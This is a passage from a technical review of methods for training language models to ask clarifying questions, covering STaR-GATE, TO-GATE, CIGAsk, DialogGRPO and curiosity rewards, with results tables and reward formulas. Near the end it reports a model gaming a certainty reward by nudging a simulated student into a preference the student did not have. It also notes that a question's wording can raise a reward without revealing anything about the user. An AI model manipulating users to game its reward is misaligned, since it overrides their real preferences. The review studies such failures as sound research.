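| Gemma-7B as the respondent in the test | 62% after one round, its highest |
| Llama 3 8B as questioner and respondent, gold responses by GPT-4 | 66% after one round |
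| Llama 3 8B in every role, including the gold responses | 65% after one round |
| Trained model's conversations, untrained model's responses | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

The questioner had trained only with Mixtral, and its advantage shrank when another model answered. The questioner may have adapted to Mixtral's way of answering, or the smaller models may have been worse at playing a persona. Either way, the advantage may also shrink with real people, who differ from Mixtral far more than Gemma does.

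The two Llama results suggest that the method doesn't need a stronger model to write the gold responses. Gold responses seem to be useful for selection because the model that writes them is given the persona, and a small model can be given it too. Andukuri and colleagues describe this test as exploratory, and it covers only one round.

### Better questions or better use of the answers?

The 72% reflects both how well a model asks questions and how well it writes a response from the answers. The last row of the table isolates the effect of the questions. In this test, the untrained model wrote both responses, one from a conversation the trained model had held and the other from one of its own, so only the questions and the resulting answers differed.

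After two rounds, the trained model's conversations led to the better response 57% of the time. That is 7 points above chance, compared with 22 for the full system, so the conversations alone account for roughly a third of the gain. If this test also used about 300 comparisons, the standard error is 2.9 points, so 57% is only modest evidence of a benefit. After three rounds, there was no benefit.

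Better questions may still have contributed more than a third of the 72%, because the two skills can depend on each other. In the sample conversation, the trained model asks about weaknesses, and Zara says that she struggles to explain her work in simple terms. The model's response begins by advising her to practise this. The untrained model never asked about weaknesses, so it had no such answer to base this advice on. The question would also not have helped a solver that ignored her reply.

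Andukuri and colleagues do not report how well the trained model writes responses from the untrained model's conversations, which would have settled much of this. A win rate close to 72% would mean that the new questions hardly mattered, while a rate near 50% would mean that the trained model needed them to do well.

They explain the 57% by saying that the untrained model had not learned to use a conversation when writing a response. This is plausible but incomplete, because the responses in the first round of training came from the untrained model itself and were meant to keep its way of responding the same. They could not easily have taught it a skill it lacked. Training on questions that follow up on details the user gave may also have made the responses more personal, but none of the experiments tests this.

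The third round is also puzzling because the untrained model's own responses did not improve in step with the probability it gave the gold responses, which rose after each round of training. The selection score measures whether a conversation makes a good response more likely, but a gold response can become millions of times more probable and still be extremely unlikely, as in the pasta example, so the model may go on writing much the same thing as before.

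### Other attempts to separate the two skills

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, studied the same split on factual questions. They used PACIFIC, a benchmark of conversations about tables of company finances. In one conversation, a user asks for the net sales of a product category, but the table covers two years. The model should ask which year the user means, then read the right figure from the table.

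Su and Healey fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on conversations of this kind. Before training, both models nearly always answered immediately. Afterwards, they usually asked questions when they should, but often failed to reach the correct answer.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification when the question is ambiguous | 0.3% | 68% | 5% | 71% |
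| Correct final answer on ambiguous questions, when the model did ask | 0% | 28% | 0% | 18% |
| Correct final answer on clear questions, when the model answered directly | 32% | 38% | 24% | 36% |

Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is answering after the clarification. Their results show convincingly that learning *when* to ask is the easy part, but the 28% and 18% also include conversations in which the model asked the wrong question. In the test, GPT-4o played the user and gave the missing detail only if the model's question matched the benchmark's. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant". A model that asked about the product instead of the year would count as having taken the correct action, but would then almost certainly fail. Su and Healey acknowledge that this can happen, but do not report how often.

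The fine-tuned Llama model got only 38% of the clear questions right, so most of its difficulty comes from the financial questions themselves and not from the need to ask. Preferences also differ from missing years, because a solver can use a vague preference partly or badly, but it either reads the correct column of a table or does not.

Keeping the solver fixed is a cleaner way to measure the effect of the questions, because any gain must then come from them. Toles, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Alexpaca*, did this with trivia questions that require several facts. They deleted one of the facts, and a questioner model had to ask for it. A second model chose a reply from a list of facts, and a third, the fixed solver, answered the trivia question. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as the questioner, using only those of its own questions that had brought back the deleted fact. After fine-tuning,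 its questions recovered 27.6% more of the lost performance than before.

Like STaR-GATE, *Alexpaca* trains a model on a selection of its own questions, but it keeps only questions that elicit a missing fact. The model had up to 40 attempts to find such a question for each example, and *Alexpaca* dropped the example if they all failed. STaR-GATE keeps the best of ten conversations even when all ten are poor. A pass-or-fail test is hard to apply to preferences because there is usually no single missing fact to check for.

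A more recent experiment shows a much larger effect from training, though it returns to using one model for both jobs. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the whole description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more or less likely according to a reward, instead of having it copy the best conversations. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description.

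When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. None of this improvement came from better guesses about what photographs usually contain. When Pranav M R and colleagues had both versions write a description without asking anything, the untrained model recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%. But the trained model both asked the questions and wrote the description, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from asking better questions and how much from using the answers better.

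The trained model's questions were also longer, by 22 to 37 words on average in the simulations. When the model could decide when to stop, its advantage was 45 to 58 percentage points. Adjusting statistically for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and descriptions reduced the advantage to between 6 and 17 points. This adjustment is probably too strict, since a good question should lead to a longer answer and a fuller description. Still, the drop suggests that much of the gain came from exchanging more information per question, as with the questions to Zara.

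People seemed to accept this. In a preregistered study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 participants tried to recreate pictures with both versions of the model and could stop answering whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained model's descriptions and images were closer to the originals. Conversations with the trained model contained more words, 267 compared with 195, but each round took about a minute and a half less. The participants always knew the answers because they had the picture in front of them, but someone choosing a recipe or a career may not know theirs.

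### Learning from bad conversations as well

STaR-GATE trains the model on only the best of the ten conversations, so the model gets no training signal that the question about wine was a poor one. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also keeps the worst conversation and trains the model to tell the two apart. It uses the same kind of requests, personas and gold responses as STaR-GATE, and selects both conversations by the log-probability of the gold response.

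Each round begins with fine-tuning on the best conversations, much as in STaR-GATE. The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse texts. Despite the name, the preference here is for one conversation over another and does not come from a person. For the questions, the loss is

$$L_{c}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_w\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w\mid t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_l\mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l\mid t)}\right)$$

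Here *q<sub>w</sub>* is the sequence of questions from the best conversation, and *q<sub>l</sub>* is the sequence from the worst. The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Dou and Liu set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls when the model makes *q<sub>w</sub>* more probable or *q<sub>l</sub>* less probable.

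Dou and Liu then apply the same formula to the final responses that followed the two conversations. They call this part the summariser, although it is a second loss on the same model and not a separate program. A setting called λ balances the two:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}L_c+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}L_o$$

With λ = 2, the loss on the responses, *L<sub>o</sub>*, has twice the weight of the loss on the questions. In conversational search, *ICR* (2025) also treats two skills separately. It trains a model first on asking clarifying questions, then on rewriting the search query, and finally on both together, on the grounds that learning both at once may confuse the model.

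The abstract of *TO-GATE* reports an improvement of 9.32%, which is the difference in percentage points between two win rates on Mistral-7B. TO-GATE won 83.15% of its comparisons against the untrained model, and STaR-GATE won 73.83%. The 9.32% figure does not come from comparing the two methods' responses directly.

| Method | Win rate on Mistral-7B | Win rate on Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without fine-tuning first | 61.33% | 56.57% |
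| STaR-GATE | 73.83% | 77.76% |
| TO-GATE | 83.15% | 81.50% |

On Gemma-7B, the lead over STaR-GATE was only 3.74 points. If the win rates come from about 300 test cases, the number Dou and Liu used in another analysis, the lead on Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead on Gemma could be. DPO alone did much worse than either method, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. The model seems to benefit from bad examples only after it has learned to imitate good ones.

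These figures are averages over two passes, one for each order of the responses, because GPT-4's verdict depended heavily on the order. STaR-GATE's response won 82.00% of the time when it came first and 65.67% when it came second. Andukuri and colleagues had randomised the order, which removes the bias on average but adds noise. Judging every pair in both orders is better, and the 16-point gap shows how imprecise the judge is.

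Removing the contrastive training on questions reduced TO-GATE's win rate on Mistral to 77.50%, and removing the summariser reduced it to 81.00%. Dou and Liu conclude that the questions matter more. This test measures something different from the one behind the 57% in STaR-GATE, so the two results need not conflict. Even without the contrastive stage, TO-GATE's questioner had trained on the best conversations, so the 5.65-point drop measures only the effect of adding bad examples. Dou and Liu did not have an untrained model write responses from the trained model's conversations. The 2.15-point drop from removing the summariser could also be chance.

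There is also some doubt about which settings produced these numbers. An earlier preprint, *TO-GATE* (2025), reports the same win rates on Mistral but gives λ as 0.33 instead of 2. That value would put three quarters of the weight on the questions, compared with one third under the published value.

As in STaR-GATE, the questions and the responses did not improve together. The conversations kept making the gold response more probable until the third round, but the quality of the final responses no longer kept pace from the second round onwards. Dou and Liu sorted cases by whether the questions were good and whether the response was good. Good questions usually led to good responses, but every method produced some cases where they did not.

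TO-GATE still evaluates each conversation as a whole. If the worst of the ten conversations opens with a sensible question about diet and then spends two unhelpful turns on wine, training makes the whole conversation less probable, including the sensible question. Correcting this requires scoring each question separately.

### Taking a profile apart to learn the questions

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require choosing between conversations. Its structure comes from diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model trains on pictures that researchers have gradually covered in noise, and learns to remove the noise step by step. The method does something similar with a description of a person's taste in films.

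The first stage starts with a complete profile. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorts the entries from general to specific and writes a question for each piece of information, such as "What kind of movie genres do you like?". The program then deletes the answers one at a time, beginning with the most specific, until the profile is empty. For example, it might delete the entry on animated musicals first, then the favourite directors, then the sense of humour.

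Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the incomplete profile with the question that would restore the missing piece. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tune a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to write that question from the incomplete profile. In use, the model starts from an empty profile and works in the opposite direction to the deletions, asking about genres before details.

The questions therefore come from a stronger model rather than the questioner's own attempts, and nobody checks whether they lead to better recommendations. The method assumes that general questions should come first. This rule is often sensible, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

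For the test, another copy of Gemma, fine-tuned to answer from a profile, played the respondent. A language model had written the profiles from users' rating histories in MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. After up to ten questions, Montazeralghaem and colleagues compared the true profile with the one the questioner had collected. They used ROUGE and BLEU, two scores between 0 and 1 that measure how much wording two texts share. Fine-tuning the questioner raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

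The trained model gathered broad information in the first five turns and then moved on to details. It also benefited from seeing its earlier questions alongside the answers, which stopped it from repeating itself. The untrained model did worse with the same history. It also repeated itself less, but its new questions were ineffective.

These scores show that the model learned to fill in a profile, which is easier than using one. No solver used the profiles to recommend a film, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra information would have improved a recommendation. ROUGE and BLEU also count matching words equally, whether they describe a favourite genre or a mild interest in special effects.

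Part of the improvement may come from learning the layout of the profiles. They have recurring headings, such as genres, directors, themes and humour, and a model trained on many profiles can learn which headings to ask about. On average, the trained questioner asked about genre and era first, then directors and visual style, and finally humour and atmosphere. A fixed questionnaire with the same headings would also follow that order, but Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not test one.

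## Rewarding each question for what its answer reveals

STaR-GATE and TO-GATE score each conversation as a whole, so the score doesn't show which question helped. A more basic problem is that ordinary training gives most assistants very little reward for asking questions.

### Why single-turn training discourages questions

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. When a rater compares a complete recipe with "Do you eat meat?", the recipe is already useful, while the question's value lies in a later recipe that the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants tend to assume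 one meaning of an ambiguous request and answer it.

Assistants ask few questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, gave seven models real requests with important information removed, and none asked a question in more than 11% of cases. Two graduate students who compared 100 of these requests with the originals thought a question was justified at least 96% of the time. A prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 2% to 47% on the vaguest requests, so that model was able to ask but rarely did so by default. These results fit the explanation about raters but don't confirm it, because the experiment did not compare the same models before and after RLHF.

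Zhang, Knox and Choi wait to judge a clarifying question until simulated users have replied to it and a model has answered each of them. They took short factual questions from Google searches for which different annotators had given different correct answers. Each of those answers defines a simulated user who has that answer in mind. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. If half the people asking about "football" mean soccer and half mean the American game, a direct answer scores 1/2, while asking which sport they mean can score 1. Direct answers win ties, which discourages needless questions.

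The researchers then trained models with DPO on pairs of better and worse questions. The table gives the results on 1,960 test questions. F1 measures the overlap between the system's answers and those users expected, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
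| Asks, further trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, further trained on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from later turns beat single-turn ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. All the systems that asked questions used the same kind of separately trained model to write the final answer, so the difference comes from what they asked.

Some of the gain may depend on the simulation, though. Scores also rose, from 31.0 to 38.3 with Llama 2, on questions that had only one correct answer and needed no clarification. GPT-4 played the users in the test and knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can hint at an answer without stating it. Real users can't give such hints because they don't know the answer.

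*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and this is repeated to produce several conversations. Each conversation is scored on task success and a language model's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length, and the reply's reward is the average score. On a document-writing task, this worked better than rewarding the immediate reply. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the untrained one and spent 10.4% less time. The reward covers every kind of helpful reply, so these results don't isolate the benefit of asking questions.

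### Realised information gain

Simulating several futures for every candidate reply takes a lot of computation. A cheaper method looks only at the answer the question received. *Realised information gain* is how much that answer raised the log-probability of the true preference or the right response. Write *h* for the conversation so far, *q* for the question, *y* for the answer, *g* for the target and *m* for the model that does the scoring. Then

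$$r(q,y)=\log m(g\mid h,q,y)-\log m(g\mid h)$$

In the earlier pasta example, the gold recipe had a log-probability of −230 before any questions and −214 after the user said they didn't eat meat. If a question about wine then lowers it to −215, the two questions have gains of 16 and −1. These add up to 15, the gain of the whole conversation, because each gain is measured from where the last one ended. Scoring each question separately gives the diet question credit even when later questions lower the log-probability.

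STaR-GATE's selection score differs from this total only by the log-probability before the conversation. That number is the same for all ten conversations about a request, so both scores rank them in the same order.

On average, the realised gain from a question equals its EIG. If the four types of eater from the first example answer wrongly one time in ten, a correct answer to "Do you eat meat?" raises the probability of the person's true type from 0.25 to 0.45, a gain of 0.85 bit. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.05, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bit, which is the question's EIG.

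This holds whenever the scoring model is correct, meaning that *m* equals the true distribution *p*. Averaging over respondents and their answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,y}[r(q,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{g,y}\log p(g\mid h,q,y)-\mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(g\mid h)$$

The average log-probability of an outcome under its own distribution is minus the entropy. The right-hand side is therefore

$$H[p(g\mid h)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(g\mid h,q,y)]=\mathrm{EIG}(q)$$

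The derivation assumes that the question itself doesn't change what the respondent wants.

No language model is a perfect scorer. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much log-probability a model loses on average by using *m* when the truth is *p*. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. By definition,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{g}\log m(g\mid h)=H[p(g\mid h)]+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(g\mid h)\,\|\,m(g\mid h)\big)$$

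The same holds after the answer. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,y}[r]=\mathrm{EIG}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(g\mid h)\,\|\,m(g\mid h)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(g\mid h,q,y)\,\|\,m(g\mid h,q,y)\big)$$

The average reward is the EIG plus the scorer's error before the answer, minus its average error afterwards. The next table applies this to the example in which 10% of users are vegetarian, with all values in bits.

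| Question and scorer | EIG | Error before | Error after | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you vegetarian?", scorer starts from the true 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The same question, scorer starts from 50% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, but the scorer gives only 70% to the diet the user states | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| A question that mentions that one user in ten is vegetarian, and gets no reply | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

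The error before the answer is the same for every question at a given point in a conversation, so only the error after the answer affects which question gets the highest reward. A good question therefore loses reward if the scorer misinterprets the reply. This is reasonable when the scorer is also the solver, since an answer the solver can't use won't improve the recipe.

The question in the last row is more worrying because it reveals nothing about the user, yet it gets a higher reward than the useful question in the row above. Its wording raises the reward by correcting the scorer's estimate of what users in general are like. This kind of effect could also explain why STaR-GATE's conversations raised the probability of the gold response even when the respondent was playing the wrong persona.

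Computing realised gain requires knowing the target, so a questioner can learn from it in practice conversations but can't use it to choose a question for a new user. EIG can be computed without knowing the target, and some methods train on it instead.

### CIGAsk: a frozen scorer and a bonus for asking

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method based on realised gain. Its main test is PACIFIC, the benchmark about company finances that Su and Healey also used. The model can reason privately, ask the user a question or give its final answer.

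The model earns up to 1 point for the overlap between its final answer and the correct one. CIGAsk adds two rewards:

- **Information gain.** A frozen model, which training leaves unchanged, computes the log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted. The difference, limited to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplied by 0.3, is the reward for the question.
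- **A bonus for when to ask.** The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for not asking about one, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

Deleting only the reply avoids the problem in the last row of the table above. The question stays in both versions, so its wording alone adds nothing to the reward. The bonus is necessary because a conversation without questions has no information gain to score.

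Training starts by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations, followed by up to 300 steps of reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each request five times, with up to three questions per attempt, and GRPO reinforces the attempts whose reward is above the group's average. CIGAsk normalises the information gains separately and applies each one at the point where the model asked the question, so a good question can get credit even if the attempt fails.

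GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant. It is instructed not to give figures and to push back on vague questions. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward but left out the year. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user restated the request, and the model answered incorrectly. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

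The table gives the results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every version except the prompted model started from the same kind of fine-tuning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | F1 overall | F1 when it asked | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 0.418 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
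| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| All three, but the model in training is the scorer | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |

The bonus clearly controls how often the model asks. Information gain seems to make the questions more useful, since F1 on requests where the model asked was 0.768 with it and 0.700 without it. But the two versions chose to ask about different requests, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. On a smaller 3B model, the version without information gain asked about as often as the full method, but its F1 after asking was close to zero.

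The full method also asks too many questions. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the model's questions were on clear requests. The method doesn't always do this. A version trained on Gemma-2-9B asked questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774.

Each result comes from a single training run, and runs seem to vary a great deal. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 0.703 with a bonus of 0.5. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none and a medium one much better than either. Chance differences of several points between runs would explain the pattern, but they would also cast doubt on the 5-point benefit of information gain.

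The last row of the table tests whether the scorer needs to stay frozen. A scorer that changes during training alters both error terms in the formula, so realised gain can rise because the model has become worse at predicting the answer *without* the reply, even if the questions are no better. CIGAsk did far worse with this kind of scorer, and its reward barely rose during training.

The reward also depends on the simulated user that answers the questions. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 7B model in this role during training, F1 was almost unchanged at 0.783, but with a 3B model it fell to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 3B model's reply matched the user's intention only once. If the user meant the first two quarters and the simulated user says "Fiscal Year 2019", the reward can penalize a good question about the period.

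### Don't Guess, Ask Wisely: looking beyond the next answer

Zhang, Bao and colleagues count recovered details instead of measuring log-probability. They built their benchmark, VagueBench, from more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant, keeping 4,930 that were complete enough to answer without asking a question. Language models listed the goals and details in each request, then wrote vaguer versions. One complete request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto that suits a business dinner, costs about $120 per person and ideally has a private room. The vague version is "Palo Alto Japanese food". A simulated user reveals the budget only if the model asks about it, and answers irrelevant questions with replies such as "you decide for me".

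The training method, DialogGRPO, gives a question *q* the reward

$$R(q)=\alpha\min(n_q,n_{\max})+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k-\lambda L_k\big)$$

The first part, the immediate gain, is the number of hidden details that the answer reveals, *n<sub>q</sub>*, capped so that one very broad question can't dominate. The second part is a lookahead value, averaged over *K* possible continuations of the conversation. *F<sub>k</sub>* measures how well the information at the end of a continuation covers the full request, and *L<sub>k</sub>* is its number of further questions, each of which carries a penalty of λ. A question that reveals nothing gets the average lookahead value at that point, minus λ for the wasted turn.

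Counting the hidden details that an answer reveals is loosely related to realised gain. If the details were all independent and equally hard to guess, counting them would be equivalent to adding up their information. In practice, a request for a private room counts as much as the choice of cuisine, although it probably matters less to the recommendation.

Running a simulated user throughout training is slow, so Zhang, Bao and colleagues map out the conversations beforehand. At each point, a stronger model, GLM-5.1, sees the hidden details and proposes several questions. The simulated user answers them, and each informative answer leads to a new point on the map. The researchers merge routes that recover the same details. They then calculate each question's *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the average at that point. Finally, they train Qwen3.5-27B to write these questions,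 giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage.

This method can fairly be described as weighted imitation of the stronger model, although the paper says it is not imitation. An exponential weight is always positive, so training raises the probability of text that GLM-5.1 wrote, and raises it most for the best questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best conversations from the same map is therefore an important baseline. The next table includes it, along with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions ahead without training.

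| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks about the vaguest requests | Coverage F1 on these | Details per question | Asks about complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 47.2% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 62.4% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the best conversations | 85.6% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.2% |

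Coverage F1 compares the information in the final response with the complete request and penalizes both omissions and unsupported assumptions. The number of details per question includes only conversations in which the model asked a question.

Fine-tuning on the best conversations produced most of the improvement, raising coverage F1 from 0.38 to 0.63. Scoring each question separately added another 0.04. The paper credits the comparison between questions for the model holding back when a request is already complete, but the fine-tuned model held back almost as much without that comparison.

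Some of the improvement evidently came from changes in how the model wrote its final response, rather than from its questions. DialogGRPO raised coverage F1 from 0.58 to 0.74 even on complete requests, where there was little to ask. As in STaR-GATE, the same model asked the questions and wrote the final response, and no test had the untrained model respond to the trained model's conversations.

The most useful result for choosing a reward comes from Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who removed two parts of their reward one at a time. Without the lookahead value, the questions recovered almost as many details (0.84 per question instead of 0.87), but coverage F1 fell to 0.60, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the immediate gain, F1 was 0.66, nearly as good as with the full method. Rewarding what each answer reveals therefore produced informative questions but not the best responses, which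 fits the difference between EIG and the expected value of information. They did not test the method without the length penalty.

DialogGRPO was also run on Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind CollabLLM. The resulting model asked questions in response to 82% of the vaguest requests, compared with 4.4% for CollabLLM. CollabLLM was trained on documents, code and mathematics, so the gap shows that what it learned transfers poorly to other requests, but not that rewarding simulated futures is a worse method.

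### Other ways to score the gain

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies realised gain to customer-service agents for shops and airlines in the τ-Bench simulation. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, monitors the agent and can ask the customer a question after each action. Its reward is the increase in the log-probability of the customer's full goal, averaged over the goal's tokens. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward, so the small model can learn when to ask without the ambiguity labels that CIGAsk needs.

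The agent doesn't change during training, so any improvement must come from the questions. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. Asking questions could do little to help one of them, Qwen3-8B, because missing information caused few of its failures. It completed 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with them and 18.0% when it received the full goal at the start.

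This system uses the model in training as the scorer, which worked badly in CIGAsk. Here, the log-probability of the goal without the exchange fluctuated but did not steadily fall, while the gap between the log-probabilities with and without the exchange widened. The reward therefore rose because the answers became more helpful. The two studies used different tasks, models and training algorithms, so their results don't show whether a frozen scorer is necessary. A frozen scorer is still safer because it can't get worse during training.

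In the same paper, rewarding only the log-probability after the exchange, without subtracting the one before, reduced average success from 17.8% to 12.8%. This drop is hard to explain. Training compares candidate questions at the same point in the same task, so the subtracted term is identical for all of them and should cancel, as it does in STaR-GATE. The drop may come from how this version scored silence, or from chance.

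*RPS* (Reinforcement Prompt Selection; Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) learns to choose among ready-made prompts instead of writing questions directly. The prompts tell a model to interview a client as a lawyer would, for example by asking open questions or confronting gaps in the story. Each round's reward is the fraction by which it reduces the remaining distance to the truth. Reducing the distance from 10 to 5 gets the same reward as reducing it from 2 to 1, which keeps late questions worthwhile. On simulated defendants from Chinese criminal cases, who tried to hide unfavourable facts, RPS did better than every fixed prompt. However, its measure only reflects whether each extracted fact resembles a true one, and doesn't penalize facts that the interview missed.

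### From missing facts to preferences

Most of these experiments are about missing facts. The Google questions, PACIFIC and the legal interviews all have correct answers, and the respondent knows the missing piece. The customers in τ-Bench want something, but the simulation fixes their goals in advance. VagueBench mixes facts with preferences, such as a budget for dinner, but only 14% of its requests ask for a recommendation or help with a decision.

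In PACIFIC, the scorer's target is a short figure, and a reply of "2019" makes one figure much more likely. A gold recipe is a target of 150 tokens, many of which reflect the style of the model that wrote it. A reply can make those tokens more likely for reasons that have little to do with what the person likes. The scorer's errors are therefore likely to matter more for preferences, and so is using a comparison that keeps the question and deletes only the reply.

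How questions are rewarded also affects whether the model asks one. CIGAsk needs requests labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous, but almost every request for a recipe leaves some preference unstated. The decision should depend on whether the answer is worth the respondent's effort. The reward in τ-Bench doesn't include this effort, so asking any question with a positive gain scores higher than not asking. DialogGRPO penalizes each further question, so its reward more closely matches the trade-off between effort and mismatch.

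The clearest test on preferences uses a much simpler target, which is whether a simulated student prefers stories or hands-on activities. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach these students. After each turn, a fixed model, Gemma 7B, estimated the probability of each type of student. One version of the reward was the rise in the log-probability of the student's true type, which equals the realised information gain. They added it to a general reward for good teaching, which did not depend on the student's type.

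They justify this with a theorem about *reward shaping*, which applies to endless conversations with discounted rewards. Adding a reward equal to the change in some measure of the current belief leaves the best strategy unchanged and may make it easier to learn. In a lesson that ends, however, the gains add up to the final log-probability minus the initial one, so the model gets more reward for finishing with an accurate belief. This changes the best strategy, which was probably necessary here because the general reward gave the model no reason to adapt to anyone.

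Gemini 1.5 Pro was given each student's type and judged which of two lessons suited that type better. The baseline was a model trained on the general reward alone.

| Added reward | Win rate, all students | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-probability of the true type | 74% | 94.5% | 53.5% |
| Probability of the true type, paid every turn | 63% | 66.5% | 59.5% |
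| Certainty about the type, right or wrong | 48% | 0.5% | 96% |

The last row shows why rewarding certainty is risky. The model could earn this reward by making the student look like one type, whatever their true type. In one lesson, a student said they loved stories, and the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and moved on to experiments with playdough. The simulated student went along with it. A reward based on the true type avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the type during training.

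The reward in the second row counts the same knowledge again every turn, and models trained on it dragged out their lessons. Rewarding only the rise in probability avoids this, because a turn that reveals nothing new gets no reward. The log-probability version also won 57.5% of comparisons on general teaching quality, so the questions did not make the lessons worse.

Almost all of its advantage came from students who preferred stories. The comparison model seems to have favoured activities by default, so asking helped the students whom that default suited badly. But because there were only two types of student, a form that asked everyone "Do you prefer stories or activities?" would reveal as much as the best possible questioner.

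Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, recommending exercise to simulated users with 20 attributes, five of which determine the right advice. The best next question depends on earlier answers. For example, money matters only for uninjured people who prefer to exercise indoors. A hand-written questioner that chose its questions based on earlier answers recommended the right exercise 88% of the time, but the paper gives no results for a trained questioner.

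## Choosing questions with an explicit model of the user's preferences

A system that explicitly models a new user's preferences can calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each candidate question during the conversation. Handa and colleagues built such a system in 2024, called OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language). They tested it on predicting which newspaper articles people prefer, the task on which GATE's open-ended questions had done best.

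### How OPEN divides the work

GPT-4 supplies the knowledge of the world and the wording, and a small statistical model does the arithmetic.

1. **Features.** GPT-4 lists ten topics that might affect which articles people choose, such as "Food and Cooking", and ranks them from most to least likely to interest readers.
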